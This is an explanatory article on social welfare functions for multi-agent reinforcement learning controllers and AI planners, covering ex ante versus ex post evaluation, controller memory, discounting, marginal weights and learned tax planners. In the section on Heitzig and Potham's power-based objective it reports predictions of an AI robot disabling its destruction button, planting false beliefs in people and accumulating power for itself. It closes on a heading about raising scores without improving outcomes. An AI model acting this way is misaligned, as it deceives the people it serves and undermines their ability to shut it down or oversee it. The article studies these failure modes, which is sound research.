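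Economists call a judgement **ex ante** if it uses expected returns and **ex post** if it uses the returns that actually result. Machine-learning researchers call the two objectives scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR), where "scalarise" means to turn a list into one number:

$$\text{SER: } W\big(\mathbb{E}[R_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[R_N]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\big[W(R_1,\dots,R_N)\big].$$

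For the sum, the two are always equal.

Under ESR, formulas that rank all certain outcomes alike can still rank gambles differently. Suppose the coin gives both agents 10 apples or both nothing. The expected product is 50, twice the product for a certain (5, 5), even though each agent expects 5 apples either way and the two always receive equal amounts. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, has an expected value of 5 in both cases. A designer who wants to judge returns ex post should therefore use the power mean $M_\alpha$, which equals $x$ whenever every agent has $x$.

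### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a coin toss to argue against Harsanyi's theorem. A government has one indivisible good, which would benefit Ann and Bob equally. It can give the good to Ann outright or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Total utility is the same either way, so Harsanyi's sum ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

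He objected to the premise that society's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. If giving the good to Ann is as desirable as giving it to Bob, the axioms imply that swapping one outcome for the other inside a lottery leaves the lottery equally desirable. A coin toss that gives the good to Ann on heads and Bob on tails must then be as desirable as giving it to Ann outright, because replacing Bob with Ann on tails means Ann gets it either way.

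Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, side with Diamond and recall a trial that followed a shipwreck in 1841. A seaman had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot. He argued that a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Someone who sees no value in equal chances as such can still accept the second argument.

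Harsanyi replied that a society should meet the same standards of rationality as a person. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since Diamond's example tests what those standards should be (Mongin and Pivato, 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*).

Harsanyi also argued that chance had already decided who was born with which talents, and asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people, he said, would see any moral gain in randomly reallocating everyone's genes. Epstein and Segal agree about reallocating genes. In their view, a lottery is an improvement only while people have equal claims, and nature's lottery may have settled those claims. They add that a utilitarian has to be indifferent to the reallocation, which seems a worse result.

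Their answer doesn't specify when to start counting chances. Suppose a state must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour, and its rule is to draft the one with green eyes. Before birth, each had the same chance of having green eyes. The rule is a fair lottery if we count chances from then, but not if we count from the day of the draft. Epstein and Segal's theory is compatible with either starting point. A designer faces the same question when agent 1 gets the best patch of the orchard in every episode. Even if the designer numbered the agents at random, few people would say that agents 2 and 3 had a fair chance.

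Another common reply is to count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, so that losing a fair toss is better for Bob than being passed over. The sum can then be higher for the coin toss without breaking any axiom. But the designer has to add this difference to the reward function, because Bob gets the same number of apples in both cases.

### What goes wrong with each approach

An ex ante rule can choose an option that is worse however chance turns out. For example, if the welfare function is the sum of square roots, the rule prefers a coin toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9) to (10, 0) for certain. With the coin, each agent expects 4.5 apples, so ex ante welfare is 4.2, against 3.2 for the certain outcome. Yet either result of the toss leaves one agent with 9 apples and the other with none, which is worse than (10, 0) by anonymity and the Pareto principle.

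An ex post rule can overrule everybody. Mongin and Pivato give an example with the same welfare function:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Each agent expects | Sum of square roots, heads or tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 | 12 |
| Narrow gap | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 | 13 |

Both agents expect more from the lottery with the wide gap, but an ex post rule ranks it lower. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico nevertheless favour the ex post approach. They observe that it usually supports spending more on preventing dangers such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm a few. If the agents care only about their own expected returns, though, a designer who overrules them can't appeal to what they want and has to argue that the final distribution matters in itself.

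Following an ex ante rule can also mean abandoning a plan partway through. If tossing a coin for a good is better than giving it to Ann, it seems that after Ann wins we should toss again, and so on forever. In an example from Epstein and Segal, such a reversal changes who gets what. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The welfare function is the product of their utilities, and a coin toss decides who gets the health.

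| What happens to the money | Before the toss, each expects | Product | After the toss, winner and loser have | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 7 | 49 | 12 and 2 | 24 |
| Both units to the loser | 6.5 | 42.25 | 10 and 3 | 30 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to divide the money equally. After the toss, a controller that applies the same formula again gives all the money to the loser. This is dynamic inconsistency, because the controller changes its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

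Epstein and Segal's remedy is to keep counting the result that didn't happen. Had the coin landed the other way, the winner would have had 2 and the loser 12. Averaging these with the actual utilities gives 7 each if the controller keeps to the plan, for a product of 49. If it switches, the averages are 6 and 7.5, for a product of 45, so it keeps to the plan. A fair lottery can settle the matter only if the losers' earlier chances still count, though a loser may find it odd that a benefit they never received counts against them. In practice, a controller can avoid the problem by working out its policy once and following it, rather than recalculating halfway through an episode. An ex post controller can recalculate safely as long as it remembers what each agent has already received.

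### Compromises

The geometric mean shows what each approach fails to distinguish.

| Option | Ex ante | Ex post | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 apples each for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A coin gives both agents 10 or both 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A coin gives one agent 10 and the other 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Agent 1 gets 10 and agent 2 gets 0 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tossing a coin for all 10 apples is as good as sharing them ex ante, but no better than favouring agent 1 ex post. Averaging the two evaluations places the coin toss between sharing and favouring agent 1, which both Diamond and an ex post egalitarian could accept. Mongin and Pivato describe several such proposals, along with the economist Marc Fleurbaey's objection that these averages can have the faults of both approaches.

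*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) instead defends a version of the ex post approach. Fleurbaey finds the "equal-equivalent" of each possible outcome, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value. The power mean is one example of an equal-equivalent. Mongin and Pivato explain that this criterion follows the agents' unanimous preferences when there is no risk or when all agents share the same fate, but can overrule them in other cases. It still ranks the coin toss equal to favouring agent 1, so Diamond's objection applies unless the designer counts fair chances separately. Fleurbaey also considers how to do that.

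### Taking turns

The product of agents' rewards can also favour different outcomes when it is calculated at each step rather than over the whole episode. Suppose two agents take turns picking one apple per step for ten steps. The product of their rewards is 0 at every step, but the product of their returns over the episode is 25. A controller that added up the products from each step would rank giving each agent a tenth of an apple at every step above taking turns, because the products would then add up to 0.1 instead of 0. Each agent would end up with 1 apple instead of 5.

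But judging only the whole episode can hide hardship. If agent 1 gets all the apples in the first half and agent 2 gets them all in the second, their returns are equal, even though each went without for half the episode. This matters if the agents have to eat as they go. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less, a compromise between judging single steps and judging whole episodes.

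Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three places to apply a nonlinear function:

- **At each step.** The risk of injury in a car crash rises steeply with the force of the impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one heavy crash.
- **To each episode's return (ESR).** A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how that treatment turns out.
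- **To the average over many episodes (SER).** A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about its average speed and power use.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues likewise recommend SER for policies that run many times, so that rewards accumulate. When the returns belong to different agents, this advice applies only if the same agents take part in many episodes, because otherwise their good and bad luck can't even out. A hospital may use one treatment policy for thousands of patients, but a good result for one patient doesn't compensate another.

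Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve all three timescales. In their example, three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. An average day at the worst task exposes the most skilled employee to 17.5 units, the next to 28 and the least skilled to 56. An S-shaped curve converts each employee's exposure into a score between 0 and 1, which falls fastest at around 25 units a day or 400 a month. If only daily exposure counts, the most skilled employee should always do the worst task. But over a 30-day month, that employee would be exposed to 525 units, which is above the 400 or so at which the monthly score falls fastest.

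The monthly curve used by Mertens and colleagues favours concentrating exposure on one employee, although they expect concern about long-term exposure to favour spreading it as evenly as possible. If we ignore daily fluctuations, equal exposure scores about 1.4 out of 3, always giving the worst task to the most skilled employee scores 1.92, and always giving it to the least skilled scores 1.98. The least skilled employee's own score is then practically zero, but the other two are safe, and the curve is so flat at high doses that further harm to the third barely lowers the total. The daily curve penalises this schedule heavily, so the example supports using several timescales at once. Mertens and colleagues know of no existing method that does this.

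### Why the controller needs a memory

An ex post controller needs information on what each agent has already received, as in the earlier example of the last apple. Suppose an episode has two steps. At the second step, the controller can choose "left", which gives the two agents (4, 1), or "right", which gives them (1, 3). Its objective is to maximise the product of their total returns.

| Returns from the first step | Totals after left | Product | Totals after right | Product |
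|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) | **4** | (1, 3) | 3 |
| (5, 1) | (9, 2) | 18 | (6, 4) | **24** |
| (1, 5) | (5, 6) | **30** | (2, 8) | 16 |

The orchard can be in the same state in all three rows, but the best action differs. The Bellman equation, the recursive equation that works for the sum, fails here because it assumes that the best way to continue depends only on the state $s$.

As before, the remedy is to add the running totals $c$ to the state. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, also change the reward, so that each action earns the increase in welfare it causes. After a first step of (5, 1), for example, the product is 5, and choosing right raises it by 19 to 24. If welfare starts at zero, these increases add up to the welfare of the final returns, and a step-by-step equation holds again:

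$$V_t(s,c) = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, W(c+r) - W(c) + V_{t+1}(s',\, c+r) \,\big],$$

where $r$ is the list of rewards from action $a$ and $s'$ is the next state. The price is a much larger problem. With three agents who can each have from 0 to 30 apples, every state of the orchard turns into $31^3 = 29{,}791$ states. If rewards can be any fraction, the number is infinite.

A controller can do much worse without memory. In an example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chance first gives one of $n$ users a reward of 1. The controller then has to leave out one user and give 1 to each of the others. With memory, it can leave out the user already rewarded, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right user with probability $1/n$. Otherwise somebody ends up with nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so the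 expected geometric mean is only $1/n$.

The same paper tested how much Welfare Q-learning depends on memory, using a simulated taxi that carries passengers on several routes and earns a separate return for each. When the researchers removed the running totals but kept everything else the method had learned, both Nash welfare and the total return fell. A taxi with memory can repeat a route several times before it switches, but one without memory can serve every route only by driving one long loop. Changing routes every 227 steps did almost as well as the full method, but the researchers had to search for that interval, and the same approach did worse in a second game about gathering resources.

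### Randomness and the two objectives

An ex ante controller doesn't need running totals, because expected returns depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. But it may need to randomise, as with rank-weighted sums. Kim, Suh and colleagues give an example with three actions, and their figures are consistent with returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The Nash product of the actual returns is highest for (4, 4), at 16. The product of the expected returns is highest, at 25, if the controller tosses a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9), since each agent then expects 5.

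The two objectives therefore need different algorithms. Under SER, a controller has to optimise all its action probabilities together, as in the convex programmes of Mandal and Gan, because the value of another apple for agent 1 depends on how many apples the whole policy gives agent 1 on average. *FairDICE* (2025) cites theoretical results that this joint optimisation is tractable for smooth, concave welfare functions. Under ESR, keeping running totals makes step-by-step planning possible again, but the earlier hardness result for expected Nash welfare still applies.

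Kim, Suh and colleagues combine the two objectives in the form

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(R)]\big).$$

$F$ turns the returns of each episode into one or more scores, and $G$ combines the expected scores. The result is SER if $F$ leaves the returns unchanged, and ESR if $G$ adds up the scores. A designer could also let $F$ take the square root of each agent's return to reflect the agents' dislike of risk, and let $G$ multiply the expected square roots to reflect the designer's own dislike of inequality between agents' prospects. Their algorithm works from a fixed set of recorded episodes and penalises policies that depart too far from the recorded behaviour. They present it as the first such method to handle ESR or the combined form.

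### Principals who discount at different rates

The sum needs no running totals, but even the sum requires some memory if agents discount the future at different rates. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study one controller that acts for several principals, the people or groups whose returns count. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them \$3 million a year. They can renovate it once, which costs each of them \$1 million in that year and raises later earnings to \$6 million a year each. Alice multiplies the value of money by 2/3 for each year of delay, and Bob by 1/3. Their discounted returns, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

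| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | **14.1** |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to renovate at once and Bob never wants to, but the sum is highest if they wait exactly two years. Nothing about the hotel changes during that time, so the controller has to count the years. If it can't count them or randomise, it does best by never renovating. Renovating with probability one quarter each year is slightly better and gives an expected sum of 13.7.

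This plan has the same weakness as the repeated coin toss. After two years the hotel is unchanged, so a controller that restarts its calculation will again decide to wait two years. It will never renovate, and the sum will be 13.5. To keep to the plan, the controller must keep discounting from the original date. After two years, Alice's future dollars count for 4/9 and Bob's for 1/9, so Alice has four times Bob's weight.

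Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, derives a more general result from a set of axioms. When discount rates can differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can consistently combine the individual rewards. Pitis proposes a combined reward that also depends on the past and needs only one extra parameter per objective.

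Bahmani and colleagues show that a controller maximising the sum of the principals' returns needs to remember only how many steps have passed. The most patient principal's interests eventually outweigh everyone else's, so from some step onwards the best policy is the one that suits this principal, with the others' interests used to break ties. Their algorithm finds that long-run policy first and then works backwards through the earlier steps. It runs in polynomial time unless some discount factors are very close together. In one of their examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the controller may have to count 762 steps. Restricting the controller to memoryless policies lowers welfare and makes the problem harder. Deciding whether such a policy can reach a given level of welfare is NP-hard, even for two principals with identical rewards.

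The sum also treats Alice's and Bob's discounted dollars as comparable. A steady income of \$3 million a year is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob, so Alice's larger numbers partly reflect her patience. If we rescale both returns so that this income is worth 3 to each of them, the best plan is to wait three years instead of two.

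## Whose returns each metric pays a controller to raise

In the hotel example, the controller ended up giving Alice's dollars four times the weight of Bob's, although its welfare function was a plain sum. Every welfare function implies weights of this kind, and they describe a controller's incentives more directly than the formula does. An agent's **marginal weight** is how much welfare rises when that agent's return rises by one small unit:

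$$w_i = \frac{\partial W}{\partial R_i}.$$

The ratio $w_3/w_1$ is an exchange rate, the amount of agent 1's return that a controller would give up to raise agent 3's by one small unit. Under policy B, where the returns are (16, 12, 8), the rates are as follows:

| Welfare function | Weights of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Exchange rate for small amounts | Most that agent 1 could lose for one whole apple to agent 3 |
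|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 : 1 : 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash product | 3 : 4 : 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 9 : 16 : 36 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Total × (1 − Gini) | 1 : 3 : 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Same with rescaled Gini | 0 : 1 : 2 | no fixed limit | 6 |
| Maximin | 0 : 0 : 1 | no fixed limit | 8 |

In the alpha family, an agent's weight is $R_i^{-\alpha}$, so the exchange rate is $(16/8)^\alpha$. In the two Gini formulas, the weights depend only on rank. The last column differs from the one before it because weights change as returns change. With the rescaled Gini coefficient, for example, losing the first 4 apples from agent 1's return has no effect on measured welfare, as in the fire example, but any further loss counts half as much as a gain to agent 3.

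Which formula favours agent 3 most depends on the starting returns. Under policy A, the rate is 10 for the Nash product and 100 for $\alpha = 2$, but still 5 for total times (1 − Gini). If the returns were (10.1, 10, 9.9), the first two rates would be barely above 1 and the third would again be 5.

### The leaky bucket

In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), the economist Arthur Okun illustrated such exchange rates by imagining money carried from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. He asked how much leakage people would accept before they stopped. The leak stands for losses from sources such as administration and weaker incentives to work. A controller with an exchange rate of $k$ accepts a leak of up to $1 - 1/k$. At policy B, the limit is zero for the sum, 50% for the Nash product, 75% for $\alpha = 2$ and 80% for total times (1 − Gini). Under maximin, the controller accepts any leak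 short of 100%.

These limits apply to the first drop. As the gap closes, the exchange rate can fall, and the controller may stop. Suppose a controller can carry apples only from agent 1 to agent 3, starting from policy B. It would stop at these returns:

| Welfare function | With a 25% leak | With a 60% leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (16, 12, 8) | (16, 12, 8) |
| Nash product | (13.3, 12, 10) | (16, 12, 8) |
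| $\alpha = 2$ | (12.4, 12, 10.7) | (13.9, 12, 8.8) |
| Total × (1 − Gini) | (11.4, 12, 11.4) | (12, 12, 9.6) |
| Maximin | (11.4, 12, 11.4) | (10.3, 12, 10.3) |

Under the Nash product and $\alpha = 2$, the controller leaves a gap between agents 1 and 3 because further transfers become less valuable as the gap narrows. Under total times (1 − Gini), transfers don't gradually lose value in this way, so the controller continues until two agents tie and their ranks are about to change.

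### An agent with almost nothing

Under the Nash product, an agent's marginal weight grows without limit as its return approaches zero. Suppose the returns are (16, 12, 0.01) and the controller has ten hours to help the agents. An hour adds one apple to agent 1 or agent 2, but only 0.01 to agent 3, whose part of the orchard is almost barren. The controller maximizes the Nash product by spending all ten hours on agent 3, which raises that agent's return to 0.11 apples and the product from 1.92 to 21.12. Spending the time on agent 2 would produce a hundred times as many apples but raise the product only to 3.52.

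Defenders of the product can reply that this depends on the other two agents having plenty already. Suppose instead that all three start with nothing, and that an hour of help gives agent $i$ a total of $p_i$ apples. The best division of the controller's time is then

$$h_i \propto p_i^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, which is the Nash product, the exponent is zero, so the controller spends the same number of hours on every agent, however hard each one is to help. It spends more time on agents that are easy to help when $\alpha$ is below 1, and more on agents that are hard to help when $\alpha$ is above 1. If an hour produces 1, 1 and 0.01 apples for the three agents, agent 3 gets 0.5% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, a third at $\alpha = 1$, 83% at $\alpha = 2$ and 98% under maximin.

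An agent that has exactly zero and can't be helped causes the opposite problem, because the product stays at zero and the controller has no incentive to help the others. Adding a constant to every return avoids both problems but changes rankings, as described earlier. If we add 1 apple to each return in the barren-orchard example, the exchange rate between agents 1 and 3 falls from 1,600 to about 17, and the controller spends all ten hours on agents 1 and 2.

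### Taxes from a formula and taxes from learning

Tax economists have long used marginal weights. In 2001 Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the tax rate that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities in a simple economy. The rate on an extra coin earned at income $z$ is

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)} .$$

Here $G(z)$ is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than $z$, scaled so that the average over everyone is 1. $a(z)$ describes the shape of the income distribution, and the elasticity $e(z)$ measures how strongly incomes respond when people keep a larger share of what they earn. For example, if $a = 2$ and $e = 0.5$, the rate is 50% when people above $z$ have no weight, 33% when they have half the average weight, and zero when they have the average weight.

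*The AI Economist* compared this formula with a planner that learns by trial and error. In its main simulation, four or ten agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each agent maximises a utility that rises with its coins, at a decreasing rate, and falls with its labour. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each year, then collects the taxes at the end and divides them equally among the agents. It can see what agents own and trade, but not how skilled they are.

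In the simulation, the agents learn how to earn under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to higher welfare once the agents have responded. This makes learning unstable, because the agents and the planner must keep adapting to each other's changes. Agents that haven't yet learned to earn may also learn to do nothing, because any work costs them more than it brings in. The researchers therefore introduced labour costs gradually, followed by taxes. They also made the planner's early choices highly random, so that the agents learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

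### The two objectives of the AI Economist

The researchers trained planners on two objectives. The first is an average of the agents' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income. They call it utilitarian, although it gives poorer agents more weight. The second multiplies productivity (the total number of coins) by equality (1 minus the rescaled Gini coefficient).

With four agents, equality times productivity gives an extra coin a weight of 3 if it goes to the poorest agent, then 2, 1 and 0 for the richest. The planner therefore benefits from the richest agent's work only through the taxes that agent pays and its trade with the others. This objective also leaves out labour, so the score still rises when a poorer agent exhausts itself to earn one more coin.

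Weighted utility does count labour, but its weights depend on income, which can make an agent's marginal weight negative. Suppose two agents work equally hard and have 100 and 1,000 coins. With the paper's utility curve, and leaving out the equal labour costs, their weighted average utility is 63.7. If the richer agent's coins increase to 5,000, that agent is better off and the other is no worse off, but the average falls to 60.8 because the richer agent's share of the weight drops from 1/11 to 1/51. Fixed weights, which Saez's formula assumes, would avoid this violation of the Pareto principle.

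The learned taxes outperformed Saez's formula on both objectives. With four agents, the gain was over 8% for weighted utility and over 12% for equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. In a simpler, one-step economy, where the formula's assumptions hold, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula.

The choice of objective made little difference to the learned taxes with four agents, but with ten the schedules diverged, and rates were lower overall for equality times productivity. The ranking of the existing tax systems also depended on the objective. Saez's taxes always did better than a version of the US federal schedule on weighted utility, but often did worse on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the planner's results depend on the objective, and adds that they assume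 agents can respond only in ways the simulation includes.

### How the taxed agents responded

A marginal weight measures the value of a coin that reaches an agent, but it doesn't show which agents a tax will affect. In the four-agent economy, only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the planner raised the rate in that bracket, this agent bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled agents, who sold them, earned less. Saez's formula leaves out this effect because it is derived on the assumption that people respond to taxes independently.

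The same interactions make the elasticity hard to estimate. A standard regression on the simulated data gave about 0.87, but Saez's taxes produced the most welfare when the researchers assumed about 3. With $a = 2$ and no weight on higher earners, using 3 instead of 0.87 would lower the formula's tax rate from about 36% to 14%.

The agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. In the four-agent economy, the learned taxes were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. With invented rates of 10% up to 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that, an agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 152 coins in tax. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 92. The agents did not do this under the US schedule. Its rates rise with income, so uneven earnings usually mean more tax. The planner's gains over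 Saez's formula include the effects of this avoidance, since the planner trained with agents that were learning it.

The first version of *The AI Economist*, from April 2020, also tested a learned tax schedule on people recruited online, without adapting it to them. The schedule achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's taxes did, and it produced higher weighted utility. This suggests that the learned taxes can work on people as well as on the agents they were trained with, although people playing a short game have fewer ways to respond than taxpayers do.

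### Later tax planners

More recent planners use language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 100 workers whose skills and backgrounds follow US census data. A planner changed the tax rates at intervals, giving the workers time to adapt. It reached less than 65% of the best attainable welfare with 8 or 16 steps between changes, and 90% with 128 steps. Karten and colleagues describe welfare under the planner as similar to welfare under Saez's taxes in one passage and as better in another.

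The welfare function $\sum_i u_i/z_i$ divides each worker's utility $u_i$ by their income before tax $z_i$, so the planner can gain when a worker earns less. A worker with an income of 50 and a utility of 100 contributes 2 to welfare. Suppose high taxes lead the same worker to earn only 10 and live mainly on the shared tax revenue. The worker is worse off, with a utility of 80, but their contribution to welfare rises to 8 because their income has fallen much more sharply than their utility.

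In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) let several governments compete for capital. Each government maximises the logarithm of its output, multiplied by (1 − Gini), where the Gini coefficient covers both income and wealth. The paper takes the logarithm to keep the numbers small, but this also changes the trade-off between output and equality. The orchard fire under policy B lowered the total times (1 − Gini), but it raises the logarithm of the total, multiplied by (1 − Gini), from 3.05 to 3.18, so a controller maximising that score would have a reason to start the fire.

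With two governments, their training method lowered the Gini coefficients of income and wealth by about 5% and raised output by about 4%, compared with a standard method. This result is evidence about the training method, not the objective. *From Gravity to Confinement* (2026) compares objectives in a mathematical model of wealth. A utilitarian planner there typically redistributes less aggressively than a maximin planner, because it still gives some weight to gains to the wealthy.

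### Cooperation rates, costs and welfare

A controller may also pursue a target that leaves out the agents' returns. Researchers who study how cooperation evolves have mostly judged institutions by how much cooperation they produce and how little they spend. The first measure includes no one's return, and the second includes only the institution's budget. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) warned that high cooperation can come with lower welfare.

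Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, compared these targets directly. In one of their games, a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give another agent a larger benefit $b$. Defectors pay nothing, so they do better, and agents tend to copy whoever does better. To counter this, an institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, which raises the cooperator's payoff by $a\theta$. If $a$ is below 1, some of the money is lost on the way, as in Okun's bucket. Welfare is the agents' total payoff minus the institution's spending. With $i$ cooperators, it is

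$$i\,\big(b - c + (a-1)\theta\big).$$

Suppose there are 100 agents, with $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, and payoffs have only a weak influence on whom agents copy (a selection intensity of 0.01). The model then gives these figures:

| Target for long-run cooperation | Reward needed per cooperator | Welfare per cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 7.1 | −0.42 |

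An institution with a 99% target would lose more through leakage than cooperation produces. Welfare would be higher with no cooperation at all, so a welfare-maximising institution would pay no reward here.

The targets don't always conflict. If $a$ is above 1, every coin spent creates more than a coin of payoff, so larger rewards raise both cooperation and welfare, and the institution's only reason to stop is its budget. If $a$ is below 1 and payoffs barely influence copying, the smallest reward both maximises welfare and minimises spending.

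Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. The institution rewarded cooperators who had fewer than three cooperative neighbours. Among the rewards that kept more than 90% of agents cooperating, the one that cost the institution least was about 2.6 per cooperator, while the one that produced the highest welfare was 3.0. By default, the agents received everything the institution spent. Its spending was then a transfer, so minimising it saved the institution money without making the group as a whole better off.

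In a follow-up, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proved that the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or, when payoffs strongly influence copying, close to the amount that just cancels the disadvantage of cooperating. They also compared rewards with fines for defectors. A fine reduces welfare twice, because the institution spends money to impose it and the defector loses money. For 100 agents, their results imply that rewards give at least as much welfare as equally efficient fines whenever at least about 9% of the money spent reaches its target. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that stable outcomes with similar levels of cooperation can differ substantially in welfare once we count the cost of maintaining them.

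### Starting from the incentives

A designer can also choose the exchange rate first and look for a formula that produces it. Suppose the designer thinks that, under policy B, a small gain for agent 3 is worth four times as much as the same gain for agent 1. Within the alpha family, this requires $(16/8)^\alpha = 4$, so $\alpha = 2$.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take this approach to an AI system that serves many people, starting from the incentives they want it to have. Their formula combines people's power instead of their returns. A person's power $I_h$ is the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of goals the person can attain. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose among eight has 3 bits. Options that may fail count for less. The system needs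 a model of how people would act if they had each possible goal, but it doesn't need information about which goals they actually have.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the rule for combining people's power from a list of axioms. Some are familiar, such as anonymity and the requirement that more power for anyone is an improvement. These four do more to shape the robot's incentives:

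- **Inequality aversion.** This is the Pigou-Dalton condition, applied to bits of power.
- **Limited trade-off.** Some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
- **Disempowerment focus.** Adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change the total.
- **Delay invariance.** Making every goal equally harder to attain, for everyone, doesn't change which of two situations is better.

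Together with the remaining axioms, either inequality aversion or limited trade-off is enough to give the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0 .$$

If $X_h = 2^{I_h}$ is the effective number of goals that person $h$ can attain, the sum becomes $\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}$. The formula therefore ranks situations as the alpha family does, with $\alpha = 1 + \xi$ and numbers of attainable goals in place of returns. Heitzig and Potham (2025) choose $\xi = 1$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 2$. Someone with twice as many attainable goals then has a quarter of the weight per goal, the same ratio as between agents 1 and 3 under policy B.

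They choose this value to protect a person's last choice. Suppose two people have two options each, so the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If the robot takes one option away from the first person, that person's term rises to 1. The sum then stays above 1, so power is lower, however many options the second person gains.

The protection weakens in larger groups. Suppose one person loses their last choice, going from two options to one, while $k$ others who also started with two options gain more. The loss outweighs any possible gains to the others only if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, this holds for only one other person. If two others each go from two options to four, their gains exactly balance the loss, and larger gains would outweigh it. Protecting one person against the combined gains of everyone else in a group of a million would require a $\xi$ of about 20. The formula would then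 be close to maximin, and Harsanyi's objection about tiny gains to the worst off would apply to it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

### What the robot is likely to do

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's likely behaviour in several small models. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, and in one model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once. It would also commit to predictable responses, since people can do more when they know how it will react. When dividing resources between two people, it would generally prefer equal shares, unless concentrating the resources increased one person's power very steeply.

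Other predictions are less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs led them to coordinate badly. It might also gain more power for itself than for the people it serves, for example through research that only it can understand. The formula gives no weight to the robot's own power, so it discourages such gains only if they reduce people's power.

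The only experimental evidence comes from the 2025 paper, in which a robot shared a small grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, open the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person, the axioms about inequality and trade-offs had no effect.

Using power instead of returns also leaves part of the comparability problem unsolved. The chance of attaining a goal gives it a natural scale, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a separate goal. If the designer counts ten kinds of apple as ten goals for agent 1 and as one goal for agent 3, agent 1 appears to have more power, and the robot will give agent 3 priority even if both agents can reach the same trees.

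## How a controller or an agent can raise the score without improving outcomes

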